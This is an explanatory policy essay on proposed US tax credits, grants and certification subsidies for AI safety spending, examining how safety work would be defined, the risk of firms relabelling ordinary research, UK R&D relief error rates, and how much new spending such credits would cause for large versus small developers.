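# Subsidies and credits for AI safety spending, and whether they reach small developers

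## Why developers underspend on safety, and the ways to pay them to spend more

Governments often pay firms to do work that they would otherwise do too little of. Tax credits for research, grants for new medicines and rebates on efficient appliances all rest on that idea. Since 2025, a few legal scholars and advocacy groups in the United States have proposed giving public money to AI developers that spend more on making their systems less likely to cause harm. This safety spending includes staff time and computing power as well as cash, and covers work such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its behavior in use.

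The money might go to frontier developers or to small ones. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and have very large computing budgets. Small developers have few staff and little revenue, and they train small models or adapt other firms' models. The US proposals are aimed mainly at frontier developers, and none has become law.

### Who gains and who pays

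Customers pay a developer for making its model more capable, and the developer keeps most of the money. But when the model does harm, much of the cost can fall on people who never dealt with the company, such as the victim of a fraud or a business whose network an attacker broke into with the model's help. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) argue in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies collect the rewards of powerful systems while society carries the risk of systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control.

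Suppose an extra round of testing costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, but only $600,000 of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that looks only at profit skips the test, even though society would gain from it. A subsidy covering a quarter of the cost would not change that decision, because the developer would still pay $750,000 to save $600,000. The subsidy would change the decision if the test saved the developer $800,000.

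Competition adds to the pressure to underspend. Economists who modelled the race towards human-level AI assume that whatever a firm spends on moving faster, it cannot spend on safety, according to a June 2026 summary by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the US technology policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites two episodes at OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024 it reportedly hurried the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to keep ahead of competitors, and an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for harmful persuasion. In the summer of 2026, ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public, OpenAI reportedly broke up the team that assessed catastrophic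 risks. The company described this as "streamlining", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. All three cases concern one company, and they cannot show how much more it would have spent if safety work had been cheaper.

Underspending can arise even when the harm does come back to somebody in the industry. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers and the provider does not. An agency's cost per unit of business is

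a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety training, N is the effective amount of safety training data behind that agency's chatbot, and β sets how fast more data reduces accidents. The provider can add data that helps every agency at once. An agency can add data that helps only itself.

The provider has to spend its money on safety before it bargains with the agencies over access fees, and those fees return to it only part of what the agencies gain. If that part is 40 percent, a dollar of training that saves the agencies two dollars earns the provider 80 cents, so it has no reason to spend the dollar. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each one's lower costs take business from its rivals.

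Many small developers are in the agencies' position, but Tsoy's result removes the case for subsidising them only for a narrow kind of harm. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes, and it measures the agencies' spending against the industry's own profit. An agency that spends too much by that standard may still spend too little once harm to third parties is counted.

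Safety findings are also easy to copy. A company that discovers a better way to look inside a model and publishes the method bears the whole cost, while its competitors use it for free. If the company keeps the method secret, it may gain an advantage, but other companies' models stay less safe than they could be. Arbel (2026) calls this the appropriability problem in *Catalytic Regulation*. The same problem justifies public support for all research, including capability research, but safety research has the further problem that developers don't pay for some of the harm their models cause. Arbel's counterexample is Volvo, which gave the three-point seat belt to the whole car industry in 1959 and built a reputation on it. Three years earlier, Ford had sold seat belts as a $9 extra and gained no competitive advantage from them.

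### What developers spend now

No frontier developer publishes its yearly safety spending in dollars. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, which describes how the company divides its computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out. When computing power served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, so it regards the figures as conservative. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more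 on people.

At six percent, Anthropic's other research gets about sixteen times as much computing power as safety does. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the imbalance across the industry at "tens to hundreds of times", so Anthropic's figure is near the bottom of their range. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone to research, and if the July week was typical, about $600 million would have gone to safety. The true amount is lower by an unknown margin, because the $10 billion also covers the cost of serving customers.

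OpenAI's new monitoring system for the riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it will not pass the cost on to customers. The figure is a rate for one system and does not show total spending.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by counting publications and staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, used the companies' publications. For a March 2026 column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and similar sources. It found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent. Three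 of the companies called the estimate too low but declined to give a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its main teams, which is a fair criticism of the method and also suggests that safety work would be hard to subsidise separately. There seems to be no comparable estimate for small developers.

### The instruments

Two invented developers, one large and one small, help compare the ways of paying. The large one, Matrix, comes from Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Matrix has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on safety. The small one, Minnow, has 25 staff, spends $1 million on safety and has no taxable income, which is common for young firms living on investors' money. The US federal tax on company profits is 21 percent, so Matrix owes $210 million before any relief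 and Minnow owes nothing.

A deduction lowers taxable income. Companies already deduct ordinary costs such as salaries, so a government that wants to favour safety through deductions has to let them deduct more than the full cost. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a scheme in which a company deducts a safety researcher's salary plus another 50 percent of it. If all of Matrix's $40 million qualified, the company could deduct an extra $20 million, which would save it $4.2 million at a 21 percent tax rate.

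A tax credit comes off the tax bill itself. At a rate of 25 percent, Matrix's $40 million earns a credit of $10 million, and its bill drops from $210 million to $200 million. Haykel describes the credit as making $10 million of income tax-exempt, but that would save Matrix only $2.1 million. Minnow's $1 million earns a credit of $250,000, but Minnow has no bill to subtract it from. It gets money that year only if the credit is refundable, meaning that the government pays in cash any part of the credit that exceeds the tax due.

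A grant is a direct payment, usually for a project that officials choose from applications. Minnow can receive one without making a profit, but someone on its staff of 25 has to write the application. A compute credit is free or discounted computing power, not a tax credit. It helps a developer that lacks the chips for its safety work but does little for one that needs to hire a researcher.

Under a certification-based subsidy, the government pays only if an outside body confirms that the developer meets a set level of safety. A developer that met the standard cheaply would collect as much as one that spent heavily, and one that failed would collect nothing, however much it spent. This avoids having to decide which costs count as safety spending, but it requires a test that measures safety.

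### The two main proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed its credit in March 2025. It would repay 25 percent of qualifying expenditure, meaning spending that the scheme's rules accept as a basis for payment, on research in eight areas: governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), transparency, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. A developer could claim the credit only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year. Haykel's example applies the 25 percent to all of Matrix's $40 million, so the previous year's total determines whether Matrix gets the credit, but not how much it gets. The developer would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public document explaining how it assesses and limits the risks of its models. The Treasury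 and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

Requiring companies to publish their findings would let every developer use what one had learned, but it would also make the credit less attractive. A company that thinks a finding gives it an edge has to weigh a credit worth a quarter of the research cost against the value of keeping the finding secret, and it will probably publish the work it values least.

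The public risk document would cost Matrix almost nothing if Matrix resembles real frontier developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such documents when Haykel wrote. Minnow would have to write one from scratch, covering security protocols, incident response, human oversight and several other subjects, in return for at most $250,000. Minnow might not even be eligible, because Haykel describes the credit as one for "developers of frontier models". His closest discussion of Minnow's tax position is a footnote suggesting that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradable for loss-making developers.

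The group aimed to get its credit into the large budget package that Republicans in Congress were preparing, Axios reported at the time. That package became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the president signed on 4 July 2025, and it contains no credit for AI safety. The act lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, as Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains. The older federal research credit continues alongside this deduction. The act also permanently lets companies deduct the full price of qualifying equipment in the year they buy it, according to the same blog's *Federal tax in AI mergers and acquisitions*. None of these provisions favours safety over capability, and the equipment rule may slightly favour capability, because most computing power goes to capability work.

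Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan is broader and includes a penalty. It begins with a credit for safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an early draft, says the credit would cover alignment research, testing against malicious inputs, work on making a model's decisions understandable, and training staff in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories that an auditor can verify and refine them later, arguing that waiting for exact measures would prolong the advantage of capability work.

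They would also give a credit to buyers of AI systems that meet a safety standard. Arbel imagines a business choosing between two model providers, only one of which comes with a tax credit of, say, 10 percent of what the business spends. The credit gives the certified provider a price advantage, so foreign developers that want American customers have the same reason to seek certification as domestic ones. If Minnow bought a certified model from a larger developer, it could claim the credit, provided it owed tax. It would also need certification for its own product to avoid a price disadvantage against certified rivals.

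The last element is recapture, in which the government takes back earlier tax benefits from a developer whose systems turn out to be unsafe and spends the money on public safety work. The 2025 draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. The 2026 article's summary of the framework mentions only recapture, which is a milder threat and doesn't affect developers that never claimed any benefits.

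### Rewards or rules

Arbel favors paying developers over regulating them largely because Washington is more likely to accept it. The federal government treats AI as a race against China, so any rule that binds only American companies looks like a handicap. A credit imposes no duty on a developer that ignores it, so no politician has to defend restricting a domestic industry. Arbel also thinks subsidies would help prepare for later rules. Nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent of the seat belt is, and subsidized research might find it. Practices that spread this way could later become the standard of reasonable care that courts apply in negligence cases.

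The one test so far went against the political claim. A Congress with little appetite for regulation passed a tax bill without a safety credit, even though a finished proposal for one was available. The proposal had appeared only about four months before the bill became law, so timing may partly explain the failure. In April 2026 Arbel was still presenting safety credits as an idea for policymakers to take up.

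Frontier developers are not short of money, but Arbel argues that the aim of a credit is to change where a rich company puts its next team of engineers, citing the US credit for rare-disease drugs as a precedent. That argument fits Matrix. Minnow may want to do more safety work but lack the cash, and a credit that only reduces a future tax bill does not give it cash now.

Arbel's most serious objection to consider is that safety work and capability work are hard to tell apart. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, whether or not the developer did anything specifically for safety. Arbel answers that outside attestation and audits can enforce the distinction, and that cheating would make no economic sense because companies already invest about as much in capability as they could want to, so diverting a modest safety subsidy would not be worth the risk to their reputation.

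This deals with a company that takes money for safety and spends it on capability, but not with relabelling, in which a company changes only the category under which it reports work it was going to do anyway. Relabelling needs no elaborate scheme, and a company with a large capability budget has more work to relabel. In its July figures, Anthropic counted computing power that served both purposes equally as capability, when no money depended on the choice. With a 25 percent credit on offer, every dollar of that shared work would be worth 25 cents more to the company if it were counted as safety.

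## What counts as safety spending

The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal would give developers 25 cents for each dollar of qualifying safety spending. Research into preventing a catastrophe and work on making a chatbot friendlier would earn the same rate if both qualified, so the effect depends mostly on how the rules define safety spending. If they included ordinary product work, the government would pay for things developers would do anyway, but if they excluded nearly all costs, developers would have little reason to change their plans.

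A definition of safety spending has to settle which activities qualify and which of their costs a company may count, such as wages, equipment or rented computers. The UK's tax relief for company research covers only projects that seek an advance in science or technology and try to overcome an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve, according to the UK tax authority (HMRC, 2023). It excludes work in the arts, humanities and social sciences, including economics.

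The American proposal lists eight areas, describes each in one line, and leaves the details to the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service. The descriptions changed between the group's two versions. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation memo, fairness research meant finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes. In Haykel's later explanation, it means making sure that all users enjoy comparable benefits, which could cover the cost of improving a chatbot's Portuguese. Research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms" is hard to distinguish from ordinary interface design. Governance includes risk management practices, so a company might claim for staff time spent writing the public risk document that the proposal requires of every claimant. Most of the governance work would probably fail the UK test because it would count as social science.

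### Five hard cases

Developers train models to follow instructions by showing them good answers and rewarding responses that people prefer. This fits the proposal's alignment area, since a model that does what people ask is closer to human values than one that ignores them. The same training also turns a text predictor into a product customers will pay for. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself lists following instructions among the ordinary things developers train models to do, in an explainer on models that cheat at their training tasks. An auditor could not separate the safety spending from the product spending, because the same staff use the same data for both. A tighter rule might accept only training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which an auditor could check by reading the training examples. But even refusals have commercial value, since a bank does not want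 its chatbot explaining how to launder money.

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, falls under transparency. It also helps engineers repair a faulty model faster, because they can see why it fails. An auditor could recognise a team that develops new interpretability methods, because it has its own payroll, code and papers. When product engineers use the resulting tools for debugging, an auditor could not tell from their timesheets which hours served safety. The UK's uncertainty test would help, since it covers inventing a method but not running a finished one on a faulty product. Companies can still describe routine debugging as the development of a new method. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* describes how a software company might frame its records so that a loop of prompting, testing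 and debugging no longer looks like routine work.

Security spending is easier to identify, because invoices for access controls and the salaries of security engineers differ clearly from product development costs. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. But the weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it guards them for its own sake, and the same precautions protect its source code and customer records. An auditor could confirm that the money went on security, but any split between protecting the public and protecting the company would be arbitrary. A small developer that adapts an openly published model has no secret weights to guard, so it gets nothing from this part of the list.

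Evaluations that the law already requires are the easiest case to judge, because an auditor can compare the claim with the statute. The proposal doesn't exclude them, so a developer could collect a credit for obeying the law. Developers can claim the credit when their spending exceeds the previous year's total, and a new testing law could by itself cause that increase. An exclusion would fix this but would call for another judgment. If the law requires one round of testing and a company runs three, someone has to decide whether the extra two were voluntary or just what a careful lawyer would recommend.

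Computing time is the hardest cost to classify, and for a frontier developer probably the one with the most money at stake. Logs show which job ran on which chips and for how long, so an auditor can check a claim for a run that served only safety. But many runs serve both safety and capability. If a tenth of the examples in a $10 million training run teach safe behavior, the developer could claim $1 million, in proportion to the examples, or the full $10 million, on the ground that safety training is useless without a trained model to apply it to. A 25 percent credit would be worth $250,000 on the first claim and $2.5 million on the second, and an auditor could not tell from the logs which claim is right. Anthropic counts computing power shared evenly between safety and capability as capability, which would be a safe rule for a tax authority to impose.

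The US federal research credit covers rented computers only if someone else owns and operates them, they are off the company's premises, and the company is not their "primary user". According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), the Treasury wrote the rule to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves, and OpenAI has asked for a new version because AI developers reserve whole blocks of a provider's chips. If a safety credit copied the current rule, a small developer like Minnow could probably count the cloud computing it rents by the hour, but a large one like Matrix might be unable to count its reserved capacity.

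### Whether developers would relabel

Arbel argues that developers would not cheat, because their capability budgets are already full, the subsidy would be modest, cheating would take elaborate schemes, and getting caught would damage their reputations.

Frontier developers plausibly spend the same amount on capabilities whatever the government does, but that gives them a reason to relabel the spending as safety work. They don't need the credit to fund capabilities, so all of it would be profit.

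The subsidy is a percentage of safety spending, so it grows as a company reclassifies other research as safety research. At Anthropic's ratio of about sixteen to one between other research and safety research, reclassifying a little over 6 percent of the other research would double the claim.

China's InnoCom program is close to an experiment on the question. It gives a lower corporate income tax rate to firms whose research spending, as a share of sales, exceeds a threshold that depends on the firm's size. If the threshold is 4 percent, a firm with sales of 100 million yuan that reports 3.9 million yuan of research needs only another 100,000 yuan to get the lower rate on all its profits. Economists call such a jump in the tax benefit a notch.

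*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to study how firms responded to a 2008 tax reform. Reported research spending rose significantly, but some of the rise was administrative spending that firms had relabelled as research to get a tax cut. The paper estimates that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending. That figure is inferred from a model of firms' choices fitted to the data, not counted from audited claims. Chen and colleagues calculate that the program would still be justified if it brought modest benefits to other firms.

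A notch gives firms an unusually strong incentive to relabel spending, so an ordinary credit that pays the same rate on every dollar should produce less relabelling at the margin. But the American proposal contains a notch. If Matrix spends $40 million on safety two years running, it gets nothing in the second year because it has not exceeded its previous total. If it relabels $100,000 of product work as safety spending, it qualifies, and on Haykel's way of calculating the credit it receives a quarter of $40.1 million, a little over $10 million.

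In simulations by Chen and colleagues, tax cuts with a threshold worked better than credits where relabelling was common. That doesn't justify the American rule, because its threshold is easier to reach. The Chinese threshold is a share of sales, so a firm well below it has to report much more research to qualify. The American threshold is the company's own spending in the previous year, which it can exceed by as little as a dollar.

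### Error and fraud in the UK relief

The UK evidence bears on Arbel's other two premises, about schemes and reputation. HMRC used to estimate that 5.5 percent of the money in its research relief for small and medium-sized firms went to claims that broke the rules. After fully auditing a random sample of 500 claims from 2020–21, it raised the estimate to 24.4 percent, or just over £1 billion.

Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of these claims. In another 25 percent, the firm had done no qualifying research but showed no sign of intending to cheat, and in 19 percent it had overstated real research. More than 90 percent of claimants used an agent, but according to *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, errors were slightly more common when a specialist had prepared the claim. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to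 2024* (2024) gives the example of a small restaurant whose agent persuades it to claim for developing recipes. The agent keeps £1,600 of the £4,000 relief, and a year later the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest.

Where a firm claimed for less than £10,000 of spending, 78 percent of the value claimed was wrong, compared with 13 percent where it claimed for more than £1 million. Minnow's $1 million would fall in the £500,000 to £1 million band, where 25 percent was wrong.

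The reputation premise holds up better for large companies. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives an estimated rate for 2023–24 of 1.3 percent for large businesses and 11.1 percent in the small-firm scheme. HMRC assigns a manager to each of the country's largest companies, and a company that expects to deal with the same official every year has a reason to be careful. Matrix might behave the same way. But officers reviewed the large claims from their desks, without the full audits that small firms went through. When these reviews replaced an older method based on assumptions, HMRC's estimate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 percent. A wrong claim also damages a company's reputation only if someone can show that it was wrong. UK officers use a definition of research that follows an international standard, but no comparable standard exists for deciding whether a shared training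 run was safety work.

The table gives HMRC's estimates of the share of small-firm relief lost to error and fraud.

| Year | Share lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | Random audits |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | Random audits |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | Random audits |
| 2024–25 | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 11.0% | Projection |

Since August 2023, companies claiming the UK's research tax relief have had to claim digitally, describe their projects on a separate form, and name a responsible officer and any agent who helped. Before that, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. HMRC increased its compliance staff for the relief from about 100 to more than 500, and by 2023–24 it was checking 17 percent of claims. It also stopped most payments into agents' bank accounts, because more than 90 percent of fraudulent or suspected fraudulent claims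 had used them. The government made the small-firm relief less generous in April 2023. A year later it merged most of the relief into a single scheme for companies of every size, keeping separate support only for loss-making small firms that spend heavily on research.

So many changes came in at once that nobody can say how much each one contributed. HMRC attributes part of the improvement to the new form, which was already in use when the claims audited for 2023–24 were filed. About a tenth of the money for small firms is still paid on wrong claims, and the government plans no further changes. The UK's public auditor is considering whether to tolerate a higher error rate, because cutting it below 1 percent may cost more than it is worth. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* concludes that governments should design schemes to prevent wrong claims from the start, which is still possible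 for a new safety credit.

The crackdown hurt honest firms. The number of small-firm claims fell 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Much of that drop looks healthy, since the steepest falls by value were in claims for less than £20,000 and in sectors such as hospitality and entertainment, where HMRC expects little research. But checks took 246 days on average in 2023–24, and 23 percent ended with no correction. CIOT (2023), the professional body for UK tax advisers, complained in a July 2023 letter that genuine claimants were thinking of giving up the relief because defending a claim cost more than the relief was worth.

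### What the remedies cost a small claimant

The cheapest remedy for a small firm is a narrow list of qualifying activities. It could include tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or contracts with outside teams that try to break the model's safeguards. Minnow could check its spending against the list in an afternoon. But officials would probably write the list with frontier developers in mind, so it could leave out much of Minnow's safety work, which may consist of watching how its adapted model behaves with one hospital's patients. The list would also go out of date quickly, because researchers keep finding new ways for models to fail.

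Pre-approval helps with cases that a list cannot settle, because a company can ask whether its spending qualifies before it spends the money. The UK has offered this for years to small firms claiming for the first time, but few have applied. In *R&D tax relief advance clearances*, the accountancy firm BDO counts only about 80 applications in 2023–24 and says the process was hard to use and did not give full certainty. In May 2026 HMRC began a pilot that lets any small or medium-sized firm ask up to two specific questions, including whether a project meets the definition of research. HMRC aims to answer within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

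The pilot is free, but a firm that uses it must still complete all the usual claim forms, according to Business Wales' *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief targeted advance assurance pilot*. Minnow would have to file one more application, but it would know that it won't have to repay a $250,000 credit two years later, which seems worthwhile. Pre-approval would not have prevented all the UK errors, because an official can agree in advance that a project is safety research, but not that the company will later charge the right hours to it.

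Somebody has to check those hours, and Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the knowledge to judge claims about AI. Tax agencies could hire technical reviewers, but they would have to compete with developers for the people best able to assess interpretability work. Good reviewers would spare a small firm some pointless questions, though its engineers would still have to answer the rest. If defending the claim takes a quarter of the year of an engineer who costs $250,000, Minnow loses $62,500, a quarter of its credit. The same amount would be less than 1% of Matrix's $10 million credit. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service has been scrutinising research credit claims more closely in recent years, so US claimants should expect such questions.

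Haykel argues that published findings would let outsiders judge whether the subsidised work was any good. Publication would expose a company that claimed the credit for something like recipe development. It would not show whether the research cost $1 million or $10 million, which determines the size of the credit, and outsiders would be least able to check security work, which companies may redact. A small firm without staff who write papers would have to take engineers off the product to write them, and some of its findings may come from a client's confidential data.

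Payment on results would spare Minnow an audit of its costs but leave it with more of the risk, because it would have to pay for the safety work, and probably for the outside assessment too, before knowing whether it would receive anything.

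## How much new spending a credit causes

Suppose the definition of safety spending works and auditors catch every mislabelled dollar. Matrix spends $40 million on safety work, claims a 25 percent credit and receives $10 million. If Matrix had already budgeted the full $40 million before it heard of the credit, the government has spent $10 million without making anyone safer.

Additionality is the share of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy, and in this case it is zero. If Matrix would have spent only $30 million without the credit, $10 million of its $40 million is new, and additionality is 25 percent. The credit costs $10 million either way. Take-up, the share of eligible firms that claim, does not measure additionality either, because every eligible developer might claim the credit without changing its plans. A tax agency can count claims and add up their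 cost, but it cannot observe what a company would have spent without the credit, so any figure for additionality is an estimate.

More spending on safety also doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The OECD policy paper *The Impact of R&D tax incentives* separates "input additionality", the extra research money, from "output additionality", the effect on innovation and firm performance. For a safety credit, the output would be a reduction in harmful failures, which is much harder to measure than payroll.

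### From the credit rate to new spending

Without a credit, Matrix funds any safety project worth at least a dollar to it for each dollar spent. With a 25 percent credit, each dollar of spending costs Matrix 75 cents, so it also funds projects worth between 75 cents and a dollar. The government pays a quarter of the cost of every project, but the credit causes only the projects in that range. The elasticity is the percentage change in spending caused by a one percent change in the tax price, and it reflects how much potential spending falls in that range.

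Let u be the tax price of a dollar of safety work after the credit, on a scale where the price without the credit is 1. For a 25 percent credit, u is 0.75. (The OECD publishes a similar figure for research in 48 jurisdictions, which it calls the B-Index.) Let S be the developer's spending with the credit and S₀ its spending without it. If the elasticity has the same size, e, at every price, then

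S = S₀ / u^e

Turned round, S₀ = S × u^e, so the new spending is S − S₀ = S(1 − u^e). The credit costs the government S(1 − u). Dividing the new spending by the cost gives

extra spending per dollar of credit = (1 − u^e) / (1 − u)

The numerator, 1 − u^e, is the additionality. The table applies the formula to Matrix, which spends $40 million with the credit in place and receives $10 million from it.

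| Elasticity (e) | Spending without the credit | New spending | New spending per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $34.6 million | $5.4 million | $0.54 |
| 1 | $30 million | $10 million | $1.00 |
| 2 | $22.5 million | $17.5 million | $1.75 |

At an elasticity of one, each dollar of credit produces a dollar of new spending, whatever the credit's rate. The U.S. Treasury Department's 2016 analysis, *Research and Experimentation (R&E) Credit*, treats that as the point where a credit does as well as a grant, assuming the grant doesn't replace money the company would have spent anyway. Below one, the company keeps part of the credit. At 0.5, Matrix puts in $30 million of its own money, down from the $34.6 million it would have spent without help. At 2, it also puts in $30 million, but would have spent only $22.5 million without help. Studies of research credits have found elasticities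 both above and below one, often higher for small firms.

A credit can be worthwhile even if each dollar of it causes less than a dollar of new spending. If a dollar of testing prevents $5 of harm, a dollar of credit that causes 54 cents of new testing prevents about $2.70 of harm.

Companies base their spending on the credit they expect to receive, so the formula overstates a credit's effect when they expect to receive less than they claim. *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that US examiners recommended cutting large companies' research credit claims for each year from 2000 to 2003 by between 16.5 and 27.1 percent. If Matrix expects to lose a fifth of its claim, a 25 percent credit affects its plans like a 20 percent one.

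The formula also measures spending rather than the amount of research done. Wages make up about 70 percent of the spending that companies claim under the US research credit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022) warns that some of the credit may end up as higher pay for the same research. Suppose Matrix's spending rises from $30 million to $40 million, but competition for the few people who can do the work raises the cost of the same work by 10 percent. The one-third increase in spending then buys only about a fifth more safety work.

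### Paying for everything or only for the increase

A volume credit applies to all qualifying spending in a year, and an incremental credit only to the part above a baseline. GAO compares them using a company that would spend $1,000 on research without a credit and might spend $100 more with a 20 percent credit. If it does, a volume credit costs the government $220, including a $200 windfall for research the company would have done anyway. An incremental credit with a baseline of exactly $1,000 costs $20 and gives the company the same incentive to spend the extra $100.

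In the same example, a volume credit capped at $80 causes no new spending. The company reaches the cap after spending $400 and skips the extra $100, because that money would earn no credit. A government might still want a cap to stop frontier developers from taking most of the budget. With a 25 percent credit capped at $1 million, Matrix would get $1 million, and the credit would give it no reason to spend more. Minnow, which spends $1 million in total, would be far below the cap and still earn 25 cents on every extra dollar.

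With an incremental credit, the rate on an extra dollar differs from the average rate on all spending. The formula's numerator stays the same, with u as the rate on the extra dollar, but the average rate replaces 1 − u in the denominator. If the baseline were exactly what Matrix would have spent anyway, the government would pay only a quarter of the new spending, so there would be four dollars of new safety work for each dollar of credit, whatever the elasticity.

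The US research credit has captured some of that advantage. GAO estimated that in 2005 it produced about $0.80 of research per dollar of forgone revenue if the elasticity was 0.5, and about $3.00 if it was 2. A volume credit of about 7 percent, which would have been equally generous on the extra dollar, would have produced roughly $0.50 and $1.90.

### What a moving baseline takes back

No tax agency knows what a company would have spent without a credit, so the usual substitute is its past spending. When Congress created the research credit in 1981, it offered 25 percent of spending above the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar earned 25 cents at once, but it also raised the average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. That cut the credit by 8.3 cents a year, or 25 cents in all. The company gained only the interest from getting the money early,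 about 2.3 cents at a rate of 5 percent.

The credit even gave some companies a reason to do less research. If a company was spending less than its average, an extra dollar earned nothing now and could still reduce its credit later. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) found that the credit stimulated between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in revenue, or 14 to 36 cents of research per dollar of lost revenue. GAO added that the research could still be worth much more to society than it cost.

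The simplified method, which Congress added in 2006, reduces the problem. It pays 14 percent of spending above half the average of the previous three years. An extra dollar earns 14 cents now but raises the baseline by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years. The company therefore loses 2.3 cents of credit in each of those years, or 7 cents in total, which is worth 6.4 cents today at 5 percent interest. The Congressional Research Service puts the yearly rise in the baseline at a third of the extra spending, but that is the rise in the average before halving.

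The current tax form uses the same method, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). A company that deducts its research costs in full can claim only 79 percent of the credit, so the 14 cents become about 11 and the 7 cents about 5.5. At a tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction already lowers the cost of a dollar of research to 79 cents, and 11 cents is 14 percent of that. The credit therefore still lowers the price of research by 14 percent, before counting the credit lost through later baselines.

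If Matrix claimed this credit on a steady $40 million a year, it would receive $2.8 million, or 7 percent of its spending. An extra dollar of spending would earn it 7.6 percent after interest. Because the two rates are so close, the credit works like a small credit on all spending, but with complicated paperwork. The Treasury Department found the same pattern in 2013 tax returns, where only 3 percent of corporate research spending earned a rate on the extra dollar well above the average rate. It suggested that a flat credit could give similar incentives for similar money, with less paperwork.

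With a low baseline, companies can also earn the credit while cutting their research spending. In a Congressional Research Service example, a firm reduces its research spending from $60 million to $55 million and still earns a $3.6 million credit, because its baseline, half of its three-year average, is only $29 million. Raising the baseline would reduce such windfalls, but GAO simulated baselines of 75 and 100 percent of the average and found that significantly more companies would lose credit by doing more research.

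Young firms have too little history for a three-year average. If a company had no research spending in at least one of the previous three years, its credit is 6 percent of its current research spending instead. In its first year, Minnow would receive $60,000 on its $1 million, or somewhat less if it also kept its full deduction.

### The proposed rule for AI developers

Governments can also use a minimum-effort rule, which sets a floor for spending and a consequence for missing it. If the consequence is a penalty, developers below the floor make up the gap at their own expense, and those above it change nothing. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, rules that enforce a minimum level of safety raise safety investment, whether they bind the provider or the firms that use its model. Weak rules don't lower investment in Tsoy's model, although an earlier model with one provider and one firm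 had predicted that they could. Strict rules cut profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The size of the floor also matters, since a $5 million floor would force Minnow to close without affecting Matrix.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would use a "maintenance of effort" floor, set at the previous year's spending, to decide who gets a subsidy. In Haykel's example, the credit applies to all of Matrix's spending, so Matrix could earn $10 million by going from $39.9 million to $40 million. If it would otherwise have stayed at $39.9 million, each dollar of credit causes one cent of new spending, far below the 14 cents at the bottom of GAO's range for the early 1980s.

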